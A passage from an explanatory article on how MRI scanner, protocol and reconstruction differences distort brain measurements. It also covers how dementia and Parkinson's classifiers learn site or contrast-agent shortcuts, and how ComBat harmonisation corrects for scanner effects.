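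In the ideal case, the magnetisation at time *t* after inversion is 1 − 2e^(−*t*/T1). With the 3T values above, white matter reaches zero after 456 ms and grey matter after 753 ms. At 850 ms, white matter has recovered to 0.45 and grey matter to only 0.09. At 1000 ms, white matter has risen by a quarter, to 0.56, while grey matter has more than doubled, to 0.20. These figures show how a modest change in timing can alter grey matter proportionally much more than white, but they are not the contrast of a finished image, because real scans start each cycle before the tissue has fully recovered and spread the readout over many pulses.

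Settings stored with scans are hard to compare across manufacturers. *Inter-scanner reproducibility of brain volumetry* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) lists repetition times of 6.7 ms for a GE scanner, 1900 ms for a Siemens and 8.2 ms for a Philips, although all three ran the same kind of sequence. The figures differ so much because Siemens gives the time between inversion pulses, whereas the other two give the time between the small excitation pulses. Other settings did differ between the scanners, with flip angles of 12°, 9° and 8° and inversion times of 400, 900 and 965 ms.

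The receive coils also make the image unevenly bright. A head coil consists of many small antennas, and each picks up the nearest tissue most strongly, so the surface of the brain can look brighter than the centre. The pattern depends on the coil, and scanners of the same model can have different coils. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) used two Siemens Prismas, with 32 and 64 channels, and two GE Premiers, with 21 and 48. Software can estimate a smooth brightness pattern and divide it out. This cannot fully correct for an uneven radio pulse, a particular problem at 3T, because the actual flip angle then varies across the head, which changes the contrast between tissues.

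A single scanner can also change over time. Warrington and colleagues tried to keep the software constant, but Philips scanners received upgrades during the study. One of them scanned six participants with the old version and 14 with the new one. Some sessions also departed slightly from the protocol because of errors by radiographers or in image reconstruction. A hospital archive covering decades contains many such changes, so images recorded as coming from one scanner may differ as if they came from several.

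### Distortion, thick slices and motion

An MRI scanner locates signals using gradients, magnetic fields whose strength should change linearly across the head. Further from the magnet's centre, the change is no longer linear, so the head looks slightly stretched or squeezed in the image. Manufacturers' software corrects this distortion, but not always consistently, so Warrington and colleagues turned the correction off on their Siemens scanners. They left it on for GE and Philips.

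In *Inter- and Intra-Scanner Variability of Automated Brain Volumetry*, Wittens, Allemeersch and colleagues (2021) measured the distortion by aligning scans of the same people from three machines in one Brussels hospital. Two scans from the same machine aligned without stretching, but scans from different machines had to be stretched by about 1% along at least one axis, and the amount hardly varied from person to person. Stretching a brain by 1% along one axis adds 1% to the volume of every structure, and stretching it by 1% along all three adds about 3%.

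Slice thickness affects small structures most. Suppose part of the hippocampus is 10 mm high and the scan has slices 5 mm thick. If the slices line up with its edges, the hippocampus fills two of them. If the head lies 2 mm higher, the hippocampus fills all of one slice, 3 mm of another and 2 mm of a third. Each voxel in the two partly filled slices averages the hippocampus with its surroundings, so the voxel's brightness matches neither. With 1 mm slices, this error can affect only the outermost millimetre at each end.

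Studies that imitate thick slices often leave out this averaging. In *Deep learning-based quantification of brain atrophy using 2D T1-weighted MRI* (2024), Park, Park and colleagues kept 20 of the 480 slices in each high-resolution scan and still separated people with Alzheimer's-type dementia from cognitively unimpaired people with an AUC of 0.873. The slices they kept were thin and sharp, as in Song and colleagues' test.

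Head motion affects the whole image because an MRI scanner records the head as a series of spatial frequencies, each of which carries information about every voxel. If the head moves partway through the scan, the frequencies are no longer consistent with each other, and the reconstructed image shows blurring and ripples even in parts of the brain far from the skull. Motion also reduces contrast between tissues. In the Paris archive, Bottani and colleagues found that 73% of the images with severe motion also had severely poor contrast.

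### Deep-learning reconstruction

Faster scanning reduces motion, and manufacturers now sell neural networks that make it possible. The scanner records only some of the spatial frequencies, and a network trained on many earlier scans helps turn the incomplete data into a clean image. Some of the fine detail depends on the training images as well as the patient, so the reconstruction software is another source of acquisition shift.

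Gil, Tabari and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning-accelerated T1-MPRAGE MRI for quantification and visual grading of cerebral volume*, tested an accelerated scan on 64 patients being assessed for memory loss. Each patient had a standard scan, which took more than five minutes, and an accelerated one, which took 2 minutes 11 seconds. One neural network reconstructed the accelerated image, and another increased its resolution within the slice from 1 mm to 0.5 mm. Radiologists judged the accelerated scan's image quality to be no worse than the standard scan's.

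FreeSurfer nevertheless measured most regions as smaller on the accelerated scans. The hippocampus was 1.7% smaller, the cingulate gyrus 3.9% smaller and the cortex of the insula 4.2% thinner. Gil and colleagues consider the two methods equivalent because the differences are small, which is reasonable for a radiologist grading atrophy by eye, but a classifier using cortical thickness could still classify a uniform thinning as disease. The networks may not have caused the change, since the two scans also differed in resolution, echo time and receiver bandwidth.

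Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of brain volume measures of accelerated 3D T1-weighted images*, isolated the effect better. They deleted part of the raw data from 42 ordinary scans to imitate faster scanning, so movement and position in the scanner were identical in both versions. They then used a commercial neural network to clean up the images. Even with only a quarter of the data, two programs that measure brain volume gave results close to those from the original scans. For the hippocampus, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.99 or higher in both programs. Agreement was weakest for the pallidum, a deep structure whose border is faint because its T1 of 652 ms almost equals that of white matter.

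However, Jung and colleagues used a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences. If a reconstruction method made every hippocampus 5% smaller, the correlation would still be close to 1. Their regression slopes for the hippocampus were between 1.01 and 1.03, which suggests that any such bias was small.

Doctors often look at percentiles rather than volumes, and the percentiles were less reliable. One program's white matter volumes had a correlation of 0.98 or higher at every speed, but its percentiles had correlations of only 0.79 to 0.84. A percentile compares a patient with healthy people of the same age and sex, whose volumes are fairly close together, so a small error in volume can change the patient's percentile a lot.

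The participants either had no brain abnormalities or were attending health checks, and some of the authors worked for the company that makes the network. No experiment here tested whether deep-learning reconstruction changes a dementia classifier's output.

### The same people on several scanners

Travelling-subject data show the combined effect of these differences. Wittens and colleagues scanned five healthy people and five patients with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's dementia. They scanned each person twice on each of three machines within about two hours: a 1.5T Philips, a 3T Philips and a 3T GE. The team had matched the protocols as closely as the manufacturers allowed.

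The two Philips machines agreed well despite their different field strengths. White matter volume differed between them by 1.1% on average, the same as between two scans on one machine. It differed by 8.7% between the 3T Philips and the 3T GE. The GE images gave about 40 cubic centimetres more white matter and 30 less grey matter, while whole-brain volume differed by less than 1%, so the software had evidently placed the border between the two tissues differently. Such a shift directly changes measured cortical thickness, which may help explain why de Vos and colleagues' thickness classifier lost more accuracy in the Dutch clinics than their classifier based on grey matter density.

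The hippocampus was more stable. Its total volume differed by 1.9% on average between two scans on the same machine and by up to 2.6% between machines. The average total volume across the ten people was almost identical on the three machines, but the left hippocampus measured slightly larger on the GE scans and the right one slightly smaller.

Liu and colleagues found much larger differences when they scanned each of 15 healthy young adults on a GE, a Siemens and a Philips 3T machine within an hour. For the hippocampus, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a person's results divided by their mean) was about 8% with FreeSurfer, 10% with FSL, another free program, and 8 to 9% with AccuBrain, a commercial one. With FreeSurfer, it was only 2 to 3% between the GE and the Siemens, but 6 to 9% in comparisons that involved the Philips.

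The protocols probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, because Liu and colleagues used each scanner's usual clinical settings without matching them. The software also matters, since white matter measurements from the same images varied by 8.1% with FreeSurfer but only 1.3% with AccuBrain. Liu and colleagues suggest that AccuBrain benefits from its large library of reference scans from many machines. AccuBrain did no better than FreeSurfer on the hippocampus.

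*PSACNN* (2019) reports similar differences between programs for images made with different settings. Its segmentation network, designed to adapt to the scan sequence, was tested on 24 people in Oslo on three Siemens scanners, with inversion times of 850 and 1000 ms. The network's volume estimates varied less than those of the competing methods for six of nine structures.

Many of the largest scanner effects are in small, deep structures. Alelyani, Gameraddin and colleagues (2026), in *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, scanned 38 healthy adults on a 1.5T GE and a 3T Siemens machine on the same day. Total brain volume differed by only 0.6%, but on the 3T machine the putamen was 13% larger, the amygdala 10% larger and the accumbens 36% larger, while the thalamus was 6.6% smaller. Faint borders probably explain some of these differences. The thalamus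 has a T1 of 783 ms at 3T, much closer to that of white matter than cortex, so a small change in contrast can move its apparent edge a long way.

Alelyani and colleagues report that the hippocampus measured 1.7% larger at 3T, a difference they found not significant (p = 0.35). A test for two separate groups of people would give that p-value, but here the same people were scanned on both machines. Their results had an intraclass correlation of 0.94, so a paired test would find the difference clearly significant. The scanner bias in the hippocampus is therefore probably real, though small. This study cannot show whether field strength caused it, because the manufacturer and the sequence also changed.

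The largest of these datasets comes from Warrington and colleagues, who scanned each of 20 healthy volunteers on six 3T machines and nine of them five more times on one machine. For hundreds of measurements from five types of MRI, they compared how much one person's results varied between scanners with how much results varied between people on one scanner. In some groups of measurements, the variation between scanners was at least as large as the variation between people. T1-weighted images were less affected by the change of scanner than diffusion and functional MRI. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The volunteers were on average 31 years old, so the data cannot show how scanners affect measurements of a shrunken brain.

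These differences affect clinical software that compares a patient with healthy people scanned on other machines. Voxel-based morphometry, for instance, maps where a patient has less grey matter than a reference group. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence-based single-subject morphometry without normative reference database* (2025) compared the usual method, using reference scans from mixed scanners, with a neural network that needs no reference group. Two readers used the maps to look for neurodegenerative disease in 227 consecutive patients, with a PET scan of the brain's sugar use as the standard. Balanced accuracy was 75.7% with the usual method and 80.4% with the network. The gain is consistent with mismatched reference scans causing errors, but the methods also differ in other ways.

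### Scanner differences and a year of Alzheimer's disease

Estimates of how fast the hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease vary with the patients and methods, so *A meta-analysis of hippocampal atrophy rates in Alzheimer's disease* (Barnes, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of earlier studies. *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease* gives rates of 4.66% a year in patients and 1.41% in healthy controls, a gap of about 3.3 percentage points. Wittens and colleagues found an average difference of up to 2.6% between machines, which would hide much of that gap if a patient had a follow-up scan on a different scanner a year later. Using the same machine reduces the problem but does not remove it. Repeat measurements of the left hippocampus on the 3T Philips machine differed by 4.5% on average, nearly as much as a patient loses in a year.

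Even research studies sometimes have to change scanners. *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss* followed healthy older people whose first scan was on a 3T Siemens and whose second was on a 3T GE. The study lists this as a limitation because the change of scanner may have affected the volume loss it measured.

A dementia classifier usually works from one scan, and scanner differences are less worrying for that purpose. The hippocampus is 20 to 25% smaller than normal at the dementia stage of Alzheimer's and 10 to 15% smaller in the form of mild cognitive impairment that mainly affects memory. A 2.6% difference between scanners is small compared with either figure. The 8% variation that Liu and colleagues found with FreeSurfer is more than half of the shrinkage in mild cognitive impairment, so early cases are most at risk of misclassification when protocols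 are unmatched.

If a scanner makes every hippocampus appear 3% larger, the error is systematic and a correction for that scanner can remove it. In Wittens and colleagues' study, average total volumes were nearly the same on all machines, so most of the variation in the whole hippocampus came from differences that changed from person to person or scan to scan. Correcting for each scanner's average could not remove those differences.

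### Poor scans and automatic quality control

Travelling-subject studies use cooperative volunteers and careful staff, so they leave out the worst scans. The Paris archive holds more than 200,000 three-dimensional T1-weighted images, too many to check by eye, and raters judged more than half of those they viewed unusable or bad. Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues (2024), in *Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses*, report poor contrast in 41% of images, motion in 28% and noise in 22%.

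Existing quality-control programs often start by dividing the brain into tissues, and this step fails most often on the images that most need checking. Loizillon and colleagues ran a standard segmentation program on small samples from the archive. It failed on 2 of 50 images with good contrast, 12 of 50 with bad contrast and 7 of 16 with severe noise. They therefore trained neural networks that work on the image directly, in several steps:

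1. They took 1,222 clean research scans and damaged copies of them. They added random noise, brought the brightness of grey and white matter closer together, or imitated a patient who holds four different head positions during the scan.
2. They tuned the noise and contrast damage to match measurements from the archive. Contrast between white and grey matter, defined as in the table above, averaged 0.16 in hospital images that raters graded as good for contrast and 0.10 in those they graded as bad.
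3. They trained separate networks to detect motion, noise and poor contrast in the damaged copies.
4. They retrained only the last three layers of each network on 3,660 hospital images that two people had graded.
5. They combined the three results into a grade of good, medium or bad and tested it on 385 other hospital images.

The system separated bad images from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 87.05%, compared with 83.57% for the team's earlier network and 91.56% for the human raters. Separating medium from good images was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 79.00% for the system and 88.27% for the raters. Bad images make up about 40% of the archive after unusable ones are removed, so if the system's sensitivity and specificity for bad images were both 87%, about 9% of the scans it accepted would still be bad.

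The networks were weakest at detecting motion in hospital images. Before retraining, they detected moderate simulated motion with a balanced accuracy of 99.5%. After retraining on hospital images, they detected moderate real motion with a balanced accuracy of only 64.4%. The human raters reached 73.2%, so the labels explain part of the difficulty, but the size of the drop also suggests that simulated motion looks different from real motion.

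Quality control removes unusable images, but differences can remain between the others. Wittens and colleagues checked all 60 of their scans for faults and measured every one, yet their two 3T scanners still gave different white matter measurements.

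## When classifiers learn scanner and protocol differences instead of disease

Suppose a hospital scans its dementia patients on a Philips machine and its healthy volunteers on a GE machine. If measured white matter volume is higher on the GE images, as it was in Brussels, it will predict the diagnosis in that hospital's data even if the disease has no effect on it. A network can then score well by telling the two machines apart. Researchers call a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data although the disease does not cause it, a shortcut. They also use the term Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues.

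### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut usually takes hold in four steps:

1. In the training data, some property of the scan goes together with the diagnosis. Doctors may order contrast agent more often for one group, or a study may recruit its patients at one site and its controls at another.
2. The network learns this property because it is easier to detect than the disease. Contrast agent brightens vessels throughout the head, whereas mild cognitive impairment reduces the hippocampus by 10 to 15%.
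3. The developers test the network on scans they held back from the same data. The property goes together with the diagnosis there too, so the shortcut raises the test score. Keeping all of each person's scans on one side of the split does not prevent this.
4. The next hospital uses scanners or contrast agent differently. The association disappears, and so does the accuracy that came from it.

Training favours signals that are easy to learn. The usual loss function is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With this loss, each scan pushes the score for the correct label upwards with a strength of 1 − *p*. That strength is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, but only 0.1 once a shortcut has raised *p* to 0.9, so the scan then has little further influence on whether the network learns anatomy.

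Suppose 80% of patients and 30% of controls received contrast agent, and a model detects only the agent. It flags 80% of the patients and clears 70% of the controls, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The table shows the same model's results at three other hospitals.

| Hospital | Patients given agent | Controls given agent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 30% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
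| Agent for half of each group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent for nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Opposite habits | 30% | 80% | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Balanced accuracy is always 50% plus half the difference between the two rates, so a hospital with opposite habits pushes the model below chance.

Real networks probably learn some anatomy as well, but a shortcut can still cancel its benefit. Suppose shrinkage is visible in 70% of patients and 30% of controls, whether or not they received the agent. A model that uses only shrinkage then has a balanced accuracy of 70%. If the training set has equal numbers of patients and controls, the best model combining shrinkage and the agent gives a 53% probability of disease for a scan with the agent but no shrinkage, and 40% for a scan with shrinkage but no agent. At a 50% cut-off, the combined model therefore classifies every scan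 the same way as the agent detector. Its balanced accuracy is 75% in the internal test, so a developer would prefer it to the shrinkage-only model. At a hospital that gives the agent to half of each group, its balanced accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC drops from 0.83 to 0.60, while the shrinkage-only model still has a balanced accuracy of 70%.

### Dementia detection in 39 Paris hospitals

*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* measured this effect in the Paris hospital archive. The work was part of a doctoral project that also developed the archive's automatic quality control, according to EDITE's *Machine learning for neuroimaging using a very large scale clinical datawarehouse*.

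The study identified patients by their diagnosis codes in the International Classification of Diseases, 10th revision (G30, for example, is Alzheimer's disease). Codes make it possible to search a very large archive, but a patient with undiagnosed dementia has no code for it. People without a dementia code also had a reason for their scan. If doctors suspected a tumour or inflammation, they probably ordered contrast agent, which a dementia assessment seldom needs. Image quality can also differ between the groups, for instance if confused patients move more in the scanner.

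The study found that imbalances in contrast agent and image quality in the training sets inflated balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. A model that detected only contrast agent would score 17 points above chance if one group received it 34 percentage points more often than the other. After removing the imbalances, the study described the remaining performance as "very poor". Even the inflated results were considerably lower than those on ADNI.

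Balancing such data means discarding many scans. At the rates in the first row of the table, 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls would include 800 patients and 300 controls with the contrast agent, and 200 patients and 700 controls without it. To have equal numbers of patients and controls in each category, a researcher could keep only 300 of each with the agent and 200 of each without it, which discards half the scans. Balancing contrast agent alone isn't enough, because the agent was much more common in the archive's bad images than in its good ones. Adding three grades of image quality makes six categories and usually discards more scans. *Contrast-enhanced to non-contrast-enhanced image translation to exploit a clinical data warehouse* tested another approach on the same kind of archive, using a neural network to remove the agent's effects from the images.

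The 17-point gap between the inflated and corrected results shows how much a developer could overestimate a classifier by testing it on a split of the same hospital data. The corrected result was poor, which shows that these networks could learn little about dementia from this archive, but scanner differences are only one possible reason. The comparison group was also harder to tell apart from patients with dementia than ADNI's, the diagnostic codes contain errors, and a balanced training set is smaller. The poor result is therefore weak evidence that routine scans hold too little information to detect dementia.

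### Site information in a Parkinson's database

Contrast agent is visible to a radiologist, but many differences between sites are not. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested whether a network could detect them in 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 41 sites, which 12 studies had collected. Another group of researchers might have used the collection to classify Parkinson's disease, a movement disorder that 46% of the participants had. Souza and colleagues instead trained a convolutional network to name the site of each scan. They used 80% of each site's scans for training and the rest for testing, and repeated the experiment with three versions of the images:

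- Ordinary scans, after software had removed the skull, evened out the brightness and aligned the brains, gave an accuracy of 85%.
- Scans after histogram matching also gave 85%. This method reshapes the distribution of brightness values in each scan to match that of a reference image.
- Maps of local volume change gave 54%. Software warps each brain onto a standard atlas, and the map records the logarithm of how much each point had to grow or shrink. It contains no brightness values.

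Histogram matching changes all voxels of equal brightness in the same way, so it cannot undo differences in blur, noise or geometry. The maps exclude brightness but keep shape, so they can show both a scanner's distortion, such as the 1% stretch between machines in Brussels, and real differences between the people at each site. Age and disease were both related to how well the network identified sites from the maps, so scanner differences alone don't explain the 54%.

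As a check, Souza and colleagues divided the 1,880 scans at random into ten artificial sites of 188 each. Accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten equal groups, so the network could not identify sites that had no distinguishing features. This is not the chance level for the real task, because the 41 real sites differ greatly in size and always choosing the largest would be right more than 1 time in 41.

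The network identified the site of 93% of healthy participants but only 75% of those with Parkinson's, and disease status and scanner type both contributed significantly to its accuracy. If diagnosis and site are associated, a disease classifier can use the site to help guess the diagnosis.

Souza, Winder and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, looked for site information inside a network trained only to detect Parkinson's, which it did with 74% accuracy. They froze every layer except the last, so the network still turned each scan into the same set of values, and then trained a new last layer to predict other attributes from those values. It predicted scanner type with 79% accuracy, site with 71% and the participant's sex with 75%, although the network had not been given any of this information during its original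 training.

A network trained specifically to name the site reached 85% on the same number of scans and sites, so the Parkinson's classifier had kept much of the site information. But this doesn't prove that it used the information to detect Parkinson's, because networks carry many image features that have no effect on the final answer. The result for sex illustrates this. In the 2023 study, whose database also held 1,880 scans from 41 sites, men made up 62.5% of the patients and 62.7% of the healthy participants. If the 2024 study used the same scans, sex by itself could hardly have helped to predict the disease. Yet the classifier's values predicted sex better than always answering "male", which would be right 63% of the time.

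Training a new layer to predict the site from a classifier's learned features can also miss a shortcut. A single layer finds only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract, while the original classifier may combine them in more complicated ways. Because the layer predicts only the listed sites, it can miss shortcuts that vary within a site, such as contrast agent use at one hospital or a software upgrade on one scanner.

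### A shortcut created by skull-stripping

Many researchers remove the skull, scalp and eyes from each scan before training, partly so that the network cannot use them. Tinauer and Langkammer (2025) found that this step, known as skull-stripping, can itself add a shortcut. They trained networks on differently prepared versions of the same ADNI scans, 990 from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from matched healthy controls.

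Accuracy was about 71% on images with the skull and about 82% without it. The team then binarised the images, setting each voxel to 0 or 1 depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter, but accuracy was nearly as high. Heatmaps, which mark the voxels that contributed most to a network's output, highlighted the outline of the brain that skull-stripping had created.

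The brain's outline in a processed scan depends on the software that removes the skull as well as on the brain itself. A shrunken brain has wider fluid-filled gaps beneath the skull, and if the software cuts differently around shrunken brains, the outline carries information about the diagnosis. Another program, or a scan with poorer contrast, may produce a different outline.

This is less clear-cut than the contrast agent case, because shrinkage does change the outline. Depending on the threshold, a binarised image can also retain the enlarged ventricles, which are a sign of disease that the network could use. Part of the 11-point gain could come from removing irrelevant tissue, which makes learning easier with fewer than 2,000 scans. The experiment shows most clearly that a network can reach high accuracy on ADNI without using the grey matter contrast that makes T1-weighted MRI attractive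 for dementia.

On scans from the team's own hospital in Graz, the reference network's accuracy fell by about 9 points and some of the other versions performed close to chance, which supports the concern about transfer. As in the Dutch clinics, both the scanners and the patients changed, so the test cannot isolate the effect of skull-stripping. That would require running two skull-stripping programs on the same scans and comparing a classifier's predictions.

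Site is another possible shortcut in these data. Tinauer and Langkammer list the ADNI sites that their scans came from, and some contributed only patients or only controls. A network that identified such a site could predict the diagnosis without detecting any disease, despite the common protocol and matched groups. Statistical correction could not separate the effects of scanner and disease at such a site.

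### Matched test sets, held-out sites and attribution maps

The most direct way to measure how much a classifier gains from a known shortcut is to remove the shortcut from the test set. For example, if patients and controls in the test set received contrast agent equally often, detecting the agent no longer helps the classifier tell them apart. The drop in balanced accuracy compared with an ordinary test set then shows how much the shortcut contributed.

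In a stricter version, the test set reverses the association found in the training set. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did this for sex and race, using ADNI scans to separate Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. In their baseline data, the training and test sets had about the same mix of men and women within each diagnosis. In the biased data, most training scans of patients came from one sex and most training scans of cognitively normal people came from the other, while the test set had the opposite pattern. The share of patients stayed the same throughout.

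Performance dropped significantly when the training data were biased by sex. Accuracy generally rose for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for rare ones. A network that had only learned less would have lost accuracy on both, so this pattern is good evidence that the network used sex as a shortcut. The drop for race was smaller, but the team had too few scans of Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance.

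The experiment shows that these networks can learn such a shortcut, but not how often published classifiers have done so, because the team created the imbalance deliberately. A matched or reversed test set also works only for correctly recorded properties. In Paris, most of the images that raters judged free of contrast agent had file labels suggesting an injection, so matching patients and controls by those labels would have left much of the shortcut in place.

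Leaving out whole sites can show whether a classifier relies on scanner or protocol differences, even if the developers haven't listed the possible differences beforehand. They train on all sites but one, test on the remaining site and repeat this for each site in turn. If a network has learned to link particular scanners with a diagnosis, its accuracy will usually fall on a scanner it has not seen. A site with only patients or only controls can't be tested properly this way, because balanced accuracy and the AUC can only be calculated when both groups are present.

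A left-out site can also share the shortcut. If all the hospitals in a region give contrast agent mainly to people with suspected tumours, the agent will predict the absence of dementia at every one of them, and a network that relies on it will pass the test at each left-out site. Sites in one study can resemble each other for similar reasons. When the 2023 network of Souza and colleagues misidentified a scan's site, it often chose another from the same study. Leaving out a whole study is therefore safer than leaving out a single site, but one test is still not enough. Mårtensson and colleagues, whose network did well at one European clinic and poorly at another, recommend testing on several external cohorts. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the scanner or the patients caused it.

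Attribution maps, such as the heatmaps from Graz, are meant to show which parts of a scan determined a classifier's answer. They are most useful when a shortcut lies somewhere the disease cannot be, such as the background or the skull. But scanner differences often affect the same places as the disease. If a scanner blurs the edge of the hippocampus, the map for a network that uses the blur will highlight the hippocampus, and a doctor may find that convincing.

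The maps can also be coarse. Grad-CAM, a common method, bases its map on the output of one of the network's late layers. In a network with five rounds of pooling, like the one that graded the Paris scans, neighbouring cells in the last layer are 32 mm apart, about three times the width of the hippocampus. Achara and colleagues used Grad-CAM and at first found no clear pattern that distinguished networks with a shortcut from those without.

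They then ranked brain regions by their importance to each network. For every region, they calculated how much its rank changed from the baseline classifier to the biased one, and from the baseline classifier to a network trained to recognise sex. A strong correlation between the two sets of changes would suggest that the biased classifiers used features of sex. With one type of network, the rank correlation was 0.85 in one sex-biased dataset and 0.59 in the other. Both calculations subtract the same baseline ranks, so even three unrelated sets of ranks with equal spread would give a correlation of about 0.5. When the team used a permutation test to allow for this, only the correlation of 0.85 remained significant.

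Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut without maps if they can scan the same person with and without it. Many patients who receive contrast agent are scanned before the injection and again a few minutes later. The disease does not change in between, so if the classifier's output shifts consistently across many patients, the agent is almost certainly responsible. Travelling-subject data allow the same test for scanners. These paired tests show whether a classifier responds to the agent or the scanner, but measuring how much of its accuracy depends on that response still requires a matched test set.

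## Correcting brain measurements statistically: ComBat and its variants

If two scanners give systematically different results, software can estimate the difference and subtract it before anyone trains a classifier. ComBat is one of the most widely used methods for this. It works on a table with one row per person and one column per measurement, such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the thickness of one region of cortex. Another column records the site of each scan.

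### From gene expression to cortical thickness

ComBat comes from genomics, where laboratories use microarrays to measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. They process samples in batches that can differ in chemicals, staff and working conditions. *Tackling the widespread and critical impact of batch effects in high-throughput data* (Leek, Scharpf and colleagues) warns that these differences become a major problem when they coincide with the outcome under study, for example when most of the patients' samples are in one batch.

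Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007. Earlier corrections often needed batches of more than 25 samples, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, but most microarray studies were much smaller. Chen, Grennan and colleagues compared six correction programs in *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (2011), and ComBat outperformed the other five by most measures.

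Brain studies have data of the same form, with sites in place of batches and brain regions in place of genes. Fortin, Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites*, applied ComBat to the thickness of 98 cortical regions. In a depression study with four sites and 187 people, a support vector machine predicted a person's site from the thickness values with 76.6% accuracy. ComBat reduced this to 36.3%, about the same as chance (36.9%). A plain regression that subtracted each site's average difference, while adjusting for covariates, reduced it nearly as much, to 38.7%. In a second study, with 236 people and seven scanners, ComBat reduced the accuracy of predicting the scanner from 67.7% to 41.0%. Always guessing the most common scanner would have been right 33% of the time, so some scanner information probably remained.

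### The model and the correction

For each measurement, ComBat assumes that

measurement = overall mean + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × noise,

or, in symbols, *y* = *α* + *Xβ* + *γ* + *δε*. The covariates *X* are known properties of the person, such as age and sex, and *β* holds their effects. The shift *γ* is the amount by which a site raises or lowers the measurement, and the scale *δ* describes how widely results scatter at that site compared with the average. The noise *ε* is whatever makes one person differ from others with the same covariates. The corrected value is

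corrected *y* = (*y* − *α* − *Xβ* − *γ*) / *δ* + *α* + *Xβ*.

Suppose the model predicts a left hippocampal volume of 5.0 cubic centimetres for a healthy person, and the site has a shift of 0.1 and a scale of 1.2. If the scan gives 5.7, subtracting 5.0 and 0.1 leaves 0.6. Dividing by 1.2 gives 0.5, and adding back the predicted 5.0 gives a corrected volume of 5.5.

At a small site, one unusual person can distort the estimated shift. ComBat reduces this problem with an empirical Bayes step, which uses all of a site's measurements to judge how plausible each estimate is. Beer, Tustison and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal ComBat*, set out the procedure:

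1. A regression estimates the mean, the covariate effects and the site shifts for each measurement.
2. The software subtracts the mean and covariate effects and divides by the standard deviation of the noise, which puts all measurements on one scale.
3. For each site, it fits a normal distribution to the shifts of all measurements, with average *m* and variance *τ*². It fits an inverse gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the squared scales.
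4. It pulls each shift towards the site's average. If *g* is the shift estimated from *n* scans, the final shift is *wg* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *w* = *nτ*² / (*nτ*² + *δ*²). The scales get similar treatment.

For example, a site's shifts might average 0.2 standard deviations with a variance of 0.04, while the shift estimated from the hippocampus alone is 0.8. If *δ* is 1, ComBat uses a hippocampal shift of 0.30 when the site has 5 scans, 0.50 when it has 25 and 0.68 when it has 100.

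This pooling helps only if a scanner affects the measurements in broadly similar ways. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* (Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) therefore corrected cortical thickness separately from fractal dimension, a measure of how intricately the cortex folds. The assumption can fail even among volumes. In Alelyani and colleagues' data, the accumbens and the thalamus shifted in opposite directions between the two scanners. At a small site, ComBat would pull both shifts towards the average and correct them too little.

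### Real atrophy lost in a two-site example

Suppose the left hippocampus averages 5.0 cubic centimetres in healthy people and 4.0 in patients. Site A's scanner reads 0.1 too low and site B's 0.1 too high. Each site scans 100 people, the measurements vary equally at both, and ComBat's pull towards the average is small enough to ignore.

If each site has 50 patients and 50 controls, the average is 4.4 at site A and 4.6 at site B. The overall mean is 4.5, so ComBat correctly estimates shifts of −0.1 and +0.1. It doesn't need the diagnoses, because illness lowers both averages equally.

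Now suppose site A has 90 patients and 10 controls, and site B has 10 patients and 90 controls. The averages become 4.0 and 5.0. Without diagnosis as a covariate, ComBat attributes the whole difference to the scanners and estimates shifts of −0.5 and +0.5.

| Average volume (cm³) | Controls, site A | Patients, site A | Controls, site B | Patients, site B | Gap between all controls and all patients |
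|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.16 |
| Corrected, diagnosis left out | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Corrected, diagnosis included | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

The gap in the uncorrected data is larger than the true gap of 1.0, and correcting without diagnosis in the model removes 64% of the true gap. The loss grows with the association between diagnosis and site. For two sites of equal size, with as many patients as controls overall, the correction preserves a share 1 − *d*² of the true gap, where *d* is the difference between the sites' proportions of patients. If patients make up 60% of one site and 40% of the other, *d* is 0.2 and 96% of the gap remains. If one site has only patients and the other only controls, *d* is 1 and none of the gap remains.

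Including diagnosis solves the problem here because ComBat then compares patients with patients and controls with controls. This depends on the ten controls at site A and the ten patients at site B. If one site had only patients and the other only controls, no calculation could separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the disease. De Vos and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they chose not to correct for differences between Graz and the Netherlands.

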